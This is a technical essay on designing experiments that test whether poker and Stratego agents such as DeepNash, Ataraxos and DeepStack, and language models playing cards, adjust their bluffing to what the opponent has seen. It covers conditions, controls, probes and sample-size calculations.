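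DeepNash uses a neural network instead of a table. The network takes a description of the position and outputs a probability for each move, without searching ahead or calculating what the opponent might hold. Training penalizes the network for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once the network's strategy settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. This brings play close to an equilibrium, whereas ordinary self-play can cycle around one.

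The description of the position consists of 82 grids, each with a number for every square of the board. Twelve of these grids, one for each type of piece, show what the opponent knows about DeepNash's own pieces. Each number is the chance that a square holds a certain type of piece, given only the rules and the moves so far. For example:

| What a DeepNash piece has done | Chance of being the 10 | Chance of being a Scout |
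|---|---|---|
| Not moved, at the start of play | 1/40 | 8/40 |
| Moved one square | 1/33 | 8/33 |
| Moved several squares at once | 0 | 1 |

Moving one square rules out the Flag and the six Bombs, which cannot move. A long move identifies a Scout, as a battle would.

These events are public, so even an equilibrium policy can respond to them. Self-play also gives DeepNash plenty of practice with both hidden and exposed pieces, and DeepNash seems to take exposure into account. In one match, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave the move zero probability, which Perolat and colleagues attribute to the value of keeping the 9 hidden.

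However, these grids record what the opponent has seen, which is not always what it believes. If an unidentified Scout has just chased an 8, a human opponent would strongly suspect that it is the 10, but the grids give it the same chance of being the 10 as any other unidentified piece that has moved. Perolat and colleagues deliberately left out deductions based on how players tend to behave. The network can account for such deductions only by using another part of its input, a record of the last 40 moves.

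For matches against people, DeepNash's designers added a rule that edits the grids, a change similar to the proposed test but made for a different purpose. A Spy would normally attack a known 10, so the rule sets a piece's chance of being a Spy to zero if the piece could have attacked the 10 but its owner made a non-attacking move instead. The rule applies to both players' pieces. Perolat and colleagues observed that it worked mostly through the grids for DeepNash's own pieces, where it gave a more accurate picture of what the human knew and prevented some inconsistent bluffs. For instance, DeepNash can no longer present a Scout as a Spy after the Scout has passed up a chance to attack the 10.

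This is some evidence that DeepNash's bluffs depend on those twelve grids. The observation is qualitative, without counts of bluffs before and after, and the rule did not significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without the rule.

Editing the grids by hand is hard because revealing one piece can change several inputs. Exposing one Scout leaves seven hidden, which changes the type probabilities of every other hidden piece. If the Scout attacked an enemy piece, its type also stays in the move record for the next 40 moves. An experimenter who changes one input and forgets the other gives the network a contradictory position. It is safer to change the game history and let the program's own code produce the inputs.

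The experimenter should also read the move probabilities directly from the network's output, before any processing. In matches, DeepNash dropped moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the other probabilities to multiples of one sixteenth, which could hide or exaggerate a small change in bluffing.

DeepNash is no longer available for testing. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against Ataraxos, and DeepMind replied that the code no longer works.

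### The agent's own hand in DeepStack and ReBeL

The poker programs DeepStack and ReBeL compute a new strategy each time they have to act. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that their program beat professional players in a study of 44,000 hands. ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, beat the professional Dong Kim over 7,500 hands.

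To compute a strategy in the middle of a hand, such a program needs each player's *range*, the probability of each hand that player might hold. An outside observer who knew the players' strategies could compute these ranges from the public events so far. The ranges and the public events together form a *public belief state*.

In the Ace-Queen-King game, the agent's range starts at one half Ace and one half Queen. If the agent plays the equilibrium, a bet changes the range to two thirds Ace and one third Queen, and a check reveals the Queen. These probabilities are necessary even though the agent knows its own card, because the opponent's best reply depends on them. A call breaks even if one third of the bets come from Queens, but earns half a chip if half of them do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about three-card poker, where a network given only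 the public events would be estimating the value of a position that has no definite value.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary referee. Each player receives one of 52 cards but cannot look at it. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee, who can see the real card, picks an action using those probabilities. After every action, both players use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for both cards. Nobody has any private information, so the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, fully describe the position. They show that this game is strategically identical to the ordinary one, provided that everyone knows everyone's strategy.

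Between decisions, DeepStack stores its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with it. It never stores the opponent's range. It updates its own range with Bayes' rule after it acts, but changes none of the stored information after the opponent acts.

The agent's own range is the closest thing in these programs to what the opponent believes about the agent's cards. An experimenter could leave the real Queen in place, edit the range and let the program compute its strategy again. If *p* is the chance of an Ace in the edited range, Ferguson and Ferguson's formula gives a bluff rate of *p*/(2(1 − *p*)), until it reaches 1:

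| Chance of an Ace in the edited range | Bluff rate the search should compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/5 | 3/4 |
| above 2/3 | 1 |

The top row represents an opponent who has seen the Queen. A range containing only Aces represents the misinformed opponent, who folds, so the agent should bet every Queen. CFR can still compute an entry for the Queen then, even though the range gives it zero probability, because the weights don't depend on how likely the player is to hold the card.

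If the bluff rate follows this table, the program can choose a suitable action for a given belief. This is expected, because its search is designed to do that. The experimenter's edit supplies the belief directly, so the test skips the earlier step of working out what the opponent believes from what it has seen. Without the edit, DeepStack would not change its range after a look, because it updates the range only for its own actions and for new public cards.

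A range also cannot describe a secret look. A public belief state contains only what everybody could work out, so editing it amounts to telling both players that the agent's card is probably an Ace. To represent a secret look, the experimenter has to expand the opponent's possible private situations to include not having looked, having seen an Ace, and having seen a Queen. This makes the position part of the enlarged game.

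This change is easiest to make in the last betting round, where the search can reach the end of the hand. Earlier in a hand, both DeepStack and ReBeL stop searching after a few actions and use a neural network to estimate the rest, and that network has no input for what the opponent has looked at. The two programs' networks would probably also handle edited ranges differently. Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's networks on millions of poker situations with random ranges, whereas ReBeL's learned from situations that came up in self-play, so an unusual range is likely to be closer to DeepStack's training data. With DeepStack, the experimenter also has to update the limits on the opponent's winnings, which would otherwise still reflect the old range.

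DeepStack's probabilities come from a deterministic calculation, so the experimenter can read the bluff rate from a single run. ReBeL instead stops its calculation at a random pass and plays the strategy from that pass, which is an equilibrium strategy only on average. It might bet every Queen in one run and none in the next, so the experimenter has to average the bluff rate over many runs. Brown and colleagues have released ReBeL's code for Liar's Dice but not for poker, so Liar's Dice is the more practical game for this version of the test.

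### The simulated opponent in Ataraxos

Ataraxos is a better candidate than DeepNash for a test on Stratego because its code is public and it plays at a higher level. It also beat Pim Niemeijer 15-1-4 without learning from him between games.

Its move network has the same kind of grids as DeepNash for what the opponent knows about the agent's pieces. It also has inputs for what each piece has done in public, such as whether it ever threatened a revealed 8, fled from one or stood next to one without attacking. These marks stay for the rest of the game, so a Scout that chased an 8 a hundred moves ago still has the record that might help it pass for a 10. The network therefore receives the evidence an opponent would use to form a belief about a piece, but no estimate of that belief.

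Ataraxos does not simply play the moves that this network suggests. Before each move, it carries out a search:

1. A separate belief network proposes possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each legal move, the program plays out the game from these arrangements for 40 moves, counting both players' moves. The move network chooses for both sides after the first move.
3. The program averages the estimated results for each legal move.
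4. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, in a single step like those used in training, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network on games that Ataraxos played against itself, so its estimates are right for an opponent who plays as Ataraxos does. The opponent in the simulated games also plays this way. If the real opponent were a beginner or had secretly looked at the pieces, the search would not account for this.

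The belief network covers only the opponent's pieces, so removing it would not test whether bluffs depend on the opponent's beliefs. When Sokota and colleagues replaced it with one that assumes random play, the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 2148 instead of 2218. Without any search, it was 2095. The belief network helps Ataraxos play well, but we can't tell from these ratings how the program decides when to bluff.

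Information about what the opponent has seen can enter the search through the simulated opponent, which uses the same move network but receives the position as the opponent would see it. If Ataraxos considers chasing an 8 with a hidden Scout, the simulated opponent sees an unknown piece approaching and may retreat. If an earlier battle exposed the Scout, the simulated opponent sees a Scout and can capture it. The chase then scores worse in the search, even if the belief network's estimates are the same.

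An experimenter can also tell the simulated opponent that the Scout is a known 10 while the piece remains a Scout. Stratego's rules do not allow this kind of false information, but the experimenter can add it to the simulated games without retraining Ataraxos. If the search works from the opponent's information, the Scout should now chase the 8 more often, because the simulated opponent will run from what it takes to be a 10.

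The last step of the search determines how far such an edit can change the bluff rate. The new probability of a move is proportional to

exp(*v*/0.022) × *m*<sup>0.91</sup> × *u*<sup>0.09</sup>,

where *v* is the move's average result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, *m* is the probability from the move network and *u* is the probability under random play. Suppose the move network gives a bluff a 10% chance and the only alternative 90%, and random play would choose either equally often. The bluff then reaches even odds if its average result is better by about 0.044, which is roughly 2 percentage points in the chance of winning. So the simulated opponent's replies can have a large effect on bluffing.

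The edit has to be modest, though. The formula includes the move network's probabilities because the simulated games are not fully reliable. When Sokota and colleagues removed those probabilities, the rating fell to 1733, far below the move network's own rating, because the search exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents did not share.

Running the test with and without search would show which part of Ataraxos produces a response. If the move network alone treats hidden and exposed Scouts differently, it learned to do so in training. Any difference that search adds comes from the replies simulated during the game. Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, may suit this comparison because its games are shorter and involve more bluffing, and the Barrage version of Ataraxos is strong with or without search. It beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21 without search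 and by 31 to 14 with it.

### Models of a particular opponent

All the programs discussed so far play as though the opponent were an equilibrium player or a copy of themselves. Other agents try to learn how a particular opponent plays, but they can model what the opponent does without modeling what it believes.

The poker agent in *Bayes' Bluff* starts with 1,000 strategies the opponent might be using. After each hand, it gives more weight to the strategies under which the opponent's actions were more likely. It then chooses a response, such as the best reply to one strategy picked at random by weight, and plays it for the whole next hand. In a small six-card game, one strategy outweighed all the others within 20 hands.

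The model assumes that the opponent's actions depend on its own cards and on public events. This assumption is false if the opponent has secretly looked at the agent's cards. Suppose an agent with this kind of model plays the Ace-Queen-King game, starting with a bluff rate of one half, against an opponent who secretly looks at every card. The opponent calls every bet from a Queen and folds to every bet from an Ace, so it calls a third of all bets. But the agent's model uses a single calling rate for both cards, and at one third a bluff appears to earn 1 − 2/3, or a third of a chip. Under this model, the agent's best choice is to bluff with every Queen, although each bluff actually loses a chip. Guazzini and Vilone's simple learner, which has no model of its opponent, would soon stop bluffing and so do better.

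For full Texas hold'em, *Bayes' Bluff* uses a model with ten parameters. Five describe how the opponent plays, including how often it bluffs and folds, and the other five describe how the opponent thinks the agent plays. An experimenter could edit this second set, for instance to make the modeled opponent expect more bluffs. But these parameters represent the opponent's belief about the agent's general strategy, not about the card the agent holds on this hand, so editing them would not test whether the agent responds to what the opponent has seen.

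Recent agents learn such models with neural networks. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained agents to compete for food on a grid where they can see only nearby squares. One network predicts where the opponent is heading and passes a map of likely destinations to a second network, which chooses the agent's moves. After training, Petran and Edelkamp replaced this map with zeros to measure how much the agent relied on it.

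How much the agent relied on the predictions during play depended on whether its training had been stable. In one stable setting, a map with scattered food and thick fog, the agent collected an average of 3.33 pieces of food per game with the predictions and 2.23 without them. With them, it collected 0.64 more pieces than an agent trained without predictions; without them, it collected 0.47 fewer. In settings where training was unstable, the agent kept part of its lead when the predictions were removed. There, the prediction model had helped the agent learn, and the trained agent needed it less.

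The same method could test whether a poker or Stratego agent uses an input about the opponent's information. Petran and Edelkamp's results need some caution because they used only three training runs per setting. They also point out that the agent had not received a map of zeros before, so the drop reflects both the lost information and the corrupted input. Replacing the input with a realistic but different value, such as the record of an exposed piece in place of a hidden one, would avoid much of this problem.

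### Three ways to deliver the news

An experimenter can use an event that the rules already contain, add an input and train the agent again, or edit the model that the agent uses in its search. The choice affects what a change in bluffing means:

| Method | Example | What a change in bluffing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Event already in the rules | A battle exposes a Scout in Stratego | The agent treats exposed and hidden pieces differently, from training or from search |
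| Retraining with an added input | A poker network receives a marker for looks and trains in the enlarged game | Training found a better strategy once looks affected the payoffs |
| Editing the model used in search | DeepStack receives a new range, or Ataraxos's simulated opponent a false view | The search chooses a different action when the opponent has different information |

Experimenters can use events in the game's rules, such as battles, without changing the agent, and the resulting inputs are familiar to it. Because they are familiar, the agent may have learned the right response to them through long practice. A battle also usually removes one piece from the board while exposing another, so the experimenter has to find or construct positions that differ only in what the opponent knows.

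Retraining works for any agent that learns, and the experimenter can choose exactly what the new input contains. But it produces a different agent. If a retrained network stops bluffing after its opponent has looked, that is little evidence of how the original network behaves, because the original may have had no way to respond to what its opponent saw.

Editing the search model leaves the trained networks unchanged and can create conditions that the game's rules don't allow. It works only for agents that search, and the experimenter has to describe the opponent's information in the form the program uses. As with DeepStack's range, this may mean supplying the inference that the test is meant to detect.

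### Frozen and retrained agents

*Discovering Agents* helps distinguish testing an agent as it is from letting it learn again. It roughly defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. In its simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, the mouse will go left.

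A thermostat fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The paper therefore counts the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. It treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not.

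When the opponent looks at the agent's card, the effects of the agent's actions change, because a bet with a Queen can no longer win the pot. To test a *frozen* agent, the experimenter switches off learning and introduces looks on individual hands. To test a *retrained* agent, the experimenter includes looks throughout a new training period and measures the bluff rate once it settles. *Discovering Agents* makes the same distinction in its mouse example. The mouse can adapt to a change that lasts through many episodes, but not to one that occurs in a single episode after it has finished learning.

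If the retrained agent stops bluffing with Queens that the opponent has seen, while the frozen one keeps doing so, the adaptation came from training and the original policy could not produce it. If the frozen agent responds correctly to a kind of change that never occurred in its training, the agent itself may have computed the response, though the unfamiliar input could also have pushed its output in the right direction by chance.

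Programs that search don't fit neatly into this division. DeepStack's networks are frozen during play, but it computes a new strategy at each decision, so it can adapt at once to an edited range. It cannot make the edit itself, so whether it counts as adapting to the opponent's information depends on whether the experimenter's edit is considered part of the system.

For the misinformed opponent, the most informative procedure combines both kinds of test. The experimenter trains a network in a game where both players know about looks, then freezes it and introduces the swapped card. The network needs one input for its own card and another for the card the opponent saw. A yes-or-no marker for looks would not indicate that the opponent saw an Ace rather than the Queen the network now holds.

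During training, these two inputs always agree when the opponent has seen the agent's card. The swapped card creates a combination that never occurred in training, with a Queen in the agent's hand and an Ace in the opponent's memory, and the right move is to bet. The network might also bet because it is responding as it did in training, when an Ace in the second input always came with a real Ace. The experimenter should therefore measure how often it bets real Aces that the opponent has seen, since the payoffs in the enlarged game don't determine that rate.

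## Choosing conditions, controls and sample sizes

If an experiment only compares Queens the opponent has looked at with Queens it hasn't, an agent that has only learned to check every Queen the opponent has looked at will do well. The experiment therefore also needs hands where the opponent has looked and bluffing is still right.

### Four conditions for the Queen

In every condition the agent holds the Queen when it has to act, the pot and the bet are 1 chip each, and the agent observes everything that happens. What the opponent has observed varies:

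- No look: the opponent has not seen the agent's card.
- Seen Queen: the opponent has looked and seen the Queen.
- Misinformed opponent: the opponent saw an Ace, and the dealer then exchanged it for the Queen while only the agent was watching.
- Witnessed exchange: the opponent saw an Ace and then watched the dealer exchange it, but did not see the new card.

| Condition | What the opponent believes | Average gain from a bluff, in chips | Bluff rate of a belief-tracking agent |
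|---|---|---|---|
| No look | Ace or Queen, equally likely | 0 | 1/2 |
| Seen Queen | Queen | −1 | 0 |
| Misinformed opponent | Ace | 1 | 1 |
| Witnessed exchange | Ace or Queen, equally likely | 0 | 1/2 |

The misinformed opponent folds to a bet only if it thinks an exchange is unlikely. Let *s* be the probability it assigns to the agent now holding a Queen. If the agent bets every card, a call earns the opponent 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1 chips on average. While *s* is below 1/3, the opponent should therefore fold and the agent should keep betting every Queen. So the test works if the opponent knows that secret exchanges happen occasionally, but not if it meets them on most hands.

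In the witnessed exchange, the new card has to be an Ace or a Queen with equal chance, whatever the old card was, and both players have to know this. If the dealer used a pack with one Ace and one Queen, an opponent who saw the Ace leave would know that the agent now held the Queen, and the right bluff rate would be 0.

Several simple rules agree with a belief-tracking agent in some of these conditions:

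| Agent | No look | Seen Queen | Misinformed opponent | Witnessed exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores looks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Never bluffs after a look | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgets the look after any exchange | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always bluffs if the opponent saw an Ace | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracks beliefs | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The rule "never bluff after a look" gives the correct action in the no-look and seen-Queen conditions, so only the two exchange conditions can distinguish an agent that follows this rule from one that tracks what its opponent has seen. Both are needed, because an agent that forgets the look after an exchange acts correctly in the witnessed-exchange condition, and an agent that bluffs whenever the opponent saw an Ace acts correctly in the misinformed-opponent condition.

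Another condition worth adding has the same sequence of events as the misinformed-opponent condition. The opponent sees the agent's Queen, and the dealer then secretly exchanges it for another Queen. The opponent's belief that the agent holds a Queen is still correct, so the agent should never bluff. An agent that bluffs after every secret exchange will bet here too.

The predictions of 0 and 1 are firmer than the predictions of 1/2 because a wrong choice loses the agent a full chip in the seen-Queen and misinformed conditions, whereas betting and checking earn it the same after a witnessed exchange. An agent that ordinarily bluffs at a rate of 0.6 should probably do the same after a witnessed exchange, so its rate there should be compared with its own no-look rate, not with 1/2. The pot-sized bet suits this test because it gives a starting bluff rate of 1/2, which leaves equal room for the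 rate to rise or fall. A larger bet would leave more room for it to fall but less for it to rise.

If the agent is a network that has practised all four conditions, it could have memorised the four answers, but a network that has never met an exchange can't be expected to respond sensibly to one. The experimenter can avoid both problems by training the network on every kind of event but saving one order of events, a look followed by an exchange, for the test. Training can include looks without an exchange, exchanges without a look, and looks that come after an exchange, with the opponent watching some of the exchanges and missing others. Throughout this training, an opponent knows the agent's card if it has looked and knows nothing about it otherwise. The test is therefore the first time that an opponent's information can be out of date. Experiments on animals and on networks in gridworlds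 have used similar conditions.

### Controls

After a hidden look, every kind of agent should bluff at its no-look rate, so a shift means that information has leaked. For instance, the game server may send the agent a record that includes the look, or the opponent may take longer to reply after looking. If the agent is a frozen program, the experimenter can check for leaks by saving its inputs with and without the hidden look and confirming that they are identical.

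Individual bets may still differ if the simulated look uses up a random number, because all later random choices in the run will then change, including the agent's own. This is harmless, and the bluff rates should still agree.

An agent might also respond to a look just because looks are unusual. To test this, the dealer can show the opponent a card that is not in play. Every card in this game is an independent draw, so the opponent learns nothing about the agent's card, and the bluff rate should not change. If it falls as much as it does after a real look, the agent is reacting to the interruption.

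This control matters particularly for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can play poker from a written description of the hand. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three fairly small models on five games, including Kuhn's three-card poker. Without a record of earlier hands, the models often chose the same action in every situation. Adding a record made their play more varied in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game where the effect could show up. Kingston and colleagues did not run a comparison with equally long text that contained no history, and they acknowledge that any longer prompt might have had the same effect. Describing a look also lengthens the prompt, so the description of the spare card should have about the same length and wording.

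The experimenter also has to check that the agent takes in the description of what its opponent has seen. An agent that bluffs at the same rate in all four conditions may be ignoring that information, or it may never have taken it in. Kingston and colleagues looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy varies its action, and in 10 of them the language model never varied its own. In Kuhn poker, the play of one model, OLMo, did not depend on which card it held. An unchanged bluff rate in such an agent is not evidence of how it treats information about what its opponent has seen.

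They deal with this problem by scoring a model's beliefs about its opponent's hidden cards only after checking that its actions or stated beliefs sometimes change with the situation. They withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, mostly because the model had never met two different situations in the same seat. The same precaution would suit the bluffing test. An agent that doesn't bet Aces more often than Queens in ordinary play should not go on to the looks.

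It is harder to tell whether the agent has registered a look. Some networks output an estimate of expected winnings as well as an action, and the Ace can be used to test whether that estimate responds to a look. In equilibrium the Ace earns 1.5 chips on average when the opponent has not looked and 1 chip when it has, so the estimate should fall by half a chip. The Queen cannot be used this way because it earns 0 in both cases.

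Experimenters can ask a language model directly who has seen which card. They should ask in a separate conversation or after the bet, because asking beforehand in the same conversation draws the model's attention to the look. Kingston and colleagues ask for beliefs in a separate request after the action.

A wrong answer still doesn't prove that the model lost the information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict hidden facts about a game from a language model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the language model's own answers in four of five comparisons. When the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different belief, the model's actions changed little. They also calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoffs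 in about 95% of games.

A flat bluff rate has at least two possible causes in an agent that can read the description. The agent may not represent what the opponent saw, or it may represent this but not use it. A probe for "the opponent has looked" can help distinguish these cases, but the experimenter should also train a second probe on the raw text of the description. If the second probe predicts what the opponent believes just as well, the agent may only be storing the words.

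### A version for Stratego

A Stratego version of the test cannot use exchanges, because pieces never change identity during a game. The experimenter can also predict only the direction of a change, because nobody can calculate how often a good player should chase an 8 with a Scout. The bluff to measure is the one from DeepNash's best-known match, in which an unrevealed Scout approaches a revealed 8.

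In the competitive Stratego rules that Sokota and colleagues set out, a threat is a move that puts a piece next to an enemy piece. The bluff rate can be the probability that the agent threatens the 8 with the Scout on its next move. Only one-square moves should count, because a longer move would reveal that the piece is a Scout. The agent's 9 should already be off the board and its 10 still in play and unrevealed, so that the 10 is the only piece the Scout could pass for.

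To compare a hidden Scout with an exposed one, the experimenter needs two games that arrive at the same position. A long move exposes the Scout without removing a piece, as a battle usually would. Suppose there are three empty squares in front of the Scout:

- In one game the Scout moves forward one square, and on the next turn one more.
- In the other game it moves forward three squares, and on the next turn one back.

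In both games, the opponent makes the same two replies, the Scout ends on the same square after the same number of turns, and every other piece is in the same place. The opponent knows the piece is a Scout only in the game with the long move. An agent whose bluffs depend on what the opponent has seen should threaten the 8 with it less often in that game, since the 8 can safely capture a known Scout.

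The agent might also threaten less with an exposed Scout because the Scout has no secret left to protect, so the agent may prefer to risk it to identify an enemy piece. A second pair of games avoids this problem by keeping the Scout hidden in both and exposing the agent's 10 in only one. For example, the agent's 10 captures an enemy 6 in one game, and its 7 captures the same 6 in the other, with the 10 and the 7 ending on the same squares in both games. Once the opponent has seen the 10 elsewhere on the board, it knows that the piece approaching its 8 must be weaker than the 8 or equal to it, so the bluff no longer works even though the Scout is still hidden. An agent that only follows the rule "don't bluff with exposed pieces" would threaten the 8 equally often in both games.

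In the control with an equally unusual event, a Scout that the opponent identified long ago can move three squares and back in another part of the board, so the opponent learns nothing from the move. The experimenter can create the false belief in the misinformed condition only inside the simulated games of a program that searches, for example by telling Ataraxos's simulated opponent that the Scout is a known 10.

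The rule against continuous chasing forbids a player to repeat certain threats, so the same move may be legal after one history and illegal after another. Measuring only the first threat of a chase avoids this problem. Sokota and colleagues built the simulator for Ataraxos to restart from any chosen position, because the search depends on this, so it is fairly easy to run the same position many times. The search is random and takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one processor with the settings from the match against Niemeijer, so a thousand repetitions of one position would take about 21 minutes.

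The experimenter should also measure how often the agent makes the bluff in ordinary play before building many positions. Players who watched Ataraxos noticed that it uses some bluffs less than people do and uses others that people think are far too risky. If it almost never chases an 8 with a hidden Scout, the rate has little room to fall when the opponent has already seen the Scout.

### Measuring the bluff rate

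It is better to run each hand once in every condition, changing only what the opponent has observed, than to compare ordinary hands on which the opponent happened to look with ones on which it didn't. That comparison would mix in other differences, such as the cards and the earlier betting. Kingston and colleagues use a similar method to test whether a model's play depends on irrelevant details. They replay the same hands with relabelled actions or rescaled payoffs and compare the results hand by hand.

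If a program outputs action probabilities, the experimenter should read them directly. When a frozen network assigns a probability of 0.48 to betting with the Queen, that is its bluff rate in that situation, and dealing the hand a thousand more times adds no information. In the Ace-Queen-King game, one reading per condition therefore gives the exact rate.

A larger game has many positions where the agent could bluff, so the experimenter averages the difference in probability over a sample of them. The uncertainty then comes from the choice of positions. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across positions, about 126 positions are enough to detect an average shift of 0.05.

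Some programs reveal only the action they choose, so the experimenter must count bets on weak hands. With language models, the count depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most probable answer. A model that gives betting a Queen a probability of 0.51 will bet every Queen, and one that gives it 0.49 will bet none. The bluff rate therefore appears to be 1 or 0 when it is about one half, and a tiny change in the underlying probability can look like a complete reversal.

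Repetition does not help at temperature 0 either. In the card game, every no-look hand with a Queen produces the same prompt, so 385 such hands count as only one observation. Kingston and colleagues found that the model never varied its action in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent at temperature 0, and in 5 at temperature 0.2. The experimenter should use a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, or read the probabilities of the words "bet" and "check" if the provider makes them available.

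Sobotka and colleagues found consistent preferences for particular action letters, regardless of what the letters stood for. Half of the hands should therefore list checking first and half betting first, and the letters assigned to the two actions should also be swapped.

### How many hands to play

The number of hands needed depends mostly on how much the bluff rate changes. If an agent bluffs half the time when its opponent hasn't seen its card and never when its opponent has, a few hands will show the difference. An agent that still bluffed half the time would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of checking ten Queens in a row.

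Smaller shifts take far more. Suppose the true bluff rates in two conditions are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. The usual formula for the number of weak-card hands in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting shifts in either direction. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it will detect a real shift of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 hands per condition.

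These are hands in which the agent holds the Queen. Random dealing would give it an Ace half the time, so the experimenter would need about 770 deals per condition. But a frozen agent cannot adapt to repeated Queens, so the experimenter can deal it the Queen every time.

With the hidden look and the spare card, the experimenter hopes to find *no* shift, but failing to detect one does not show that there is none. Suppose an agent bets 50 of 100 Queens without a look and 45 of 100 after a hidden look. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 9. With 100 hands per condition, an experiment would miss a real fall in the betting rate from 0.5 to 0.4 about seven times in ten.

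To show that two rates are practically the same, the experimenter has to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule out differences of that size. This is an equivalence test. It consists of two tests, one to rule out a rise of *d* or more and one to rule out an equally large fall, and the experimenter can claim equivalence only if both succeed. If both true rates are *p*, the number of hands per condition is

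*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)<sup>2</sup> × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*<sup>2</sup>.

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, this is about 1,700. The table gives some other cases, all with 80% power:

| Aim | Weak-card hands per condition |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 | 55 |
| Detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 | 385 |
| Detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 | 1,562 |
| Show that two rates near 0.5 differ by less than 0.10 | 429 |
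| Show that two rates near 0.5 differ by less than 0.05 | 1,713 |
| Show that two rates near 0.5 differ by less than 0.02 | 10,705 |

The witnessed exchange condition also needs an equivalence test, because an agent that tracks beliefs should bluff as often there as when its opponent has not had a look. Playing 1,700 hands per condition is enough for all the comparisons above except the strictest.

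Four conditions and several controls allow many comparisons, and if each has a 5% risk of a false positive, one may well show a shift by chance. The experimenter should name the important comparisons beforehand. Comparing the misinformed-opponent condition with the witnessed-exchange condition would be a sensible choice, because the agent sees the same cards and the same exchange in both. Dividing the 5% risk among three planned comparisons raises the number of hands needed from 385 to 513.

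These formulas treat hands as independent, so they underestimate the data needed for an agent that learns as it plays or keeps notes from hand to hand, because one early surprise can affect hundreds of later bets. The experimenter should restart such an agent many times and treat each restart as one observation.

### Several training runs

Counting more hands gives a better estimate of one agent's bluff rate, but two agents trained in the same way may have different rates. The Ace-Queen-King game has only one equilibrium, but many other games have more than one. In Kuhn's three-card game, the first player can bet with the lowest card at any rate from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium, if it bets with the highest card three times as often.

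Suppose an experimenter trains one agent on Kuhn's game without looks and another with looks, and finds that the first bluffs 30% of the time and the second 10%. The looks may have caused the difference, or the two training runs may have settled on different equilibria of the ordinary game. Playing a million hands with each agent would confirm these rates but would not show what caused the difference.

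The remedy is to train several agents with looks and several without, each from a different random seed, and to treat each training run as one observation. If the runs' bluff rates were spread evenly over Kuhn's range, their standard deviation would be just under 0.1, and detecting an average difference of 0.1 would take about 15 runs of each kind.

The untreated agents should get the same amount of training and the same network inputs as the treated agents. Ideally they would also be told just as often that the opponent has looked at a card, but the opponent would see only a spare card. Otherwise the extra training or the extra input might account for the difference between the groups.

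Repeating the training several times costs little for small card games. For Stratego it used to be too expensive: Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash once would cost between 3 and 4.5 million dollars at 2025 prices. They put Ataraxos at under 8,000 dollars, so ten runs would cost less than 80,000. They also trained versions from three random starting points to compare ways of averaging the network's weights during training. Keeping a running average of the weights reduced the variation in playing strength between runs. It might be useful here too, although it may not reduce the variation in bluff rate.

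Testing a single frozen agent avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, because the experimenter compares the agent with itself. But the result then applies only to that agent. To claim that a training method produces agents of a certain kind, the experimenter needs to test agents from several training runs.

### How three studies score bluffing

Researchers have measured bluffing in game-playing programs before, and it would be convenient if an existing score could stand in for all this.

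*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) counted bluffs in logs of play. Leduc Hold'em is a small form of poker in which each player has one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. The study used a full 52-card deck instead of the usual six cards. One agent used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to estimate how much each action will earn. The two trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

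The simpler of their two bluff detectors counts any raise with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff. The other starts from a definition that mentions beliefs. An action is a bluff if the hand is weaker than the opponent would expect after seeing the action, and the action earns more on average than checking or calling. Taken literally, this definition would exclude every equilibrium bluff in the Ace-Queen-King game, because betting the Queen there earns exactly as much as checking it.

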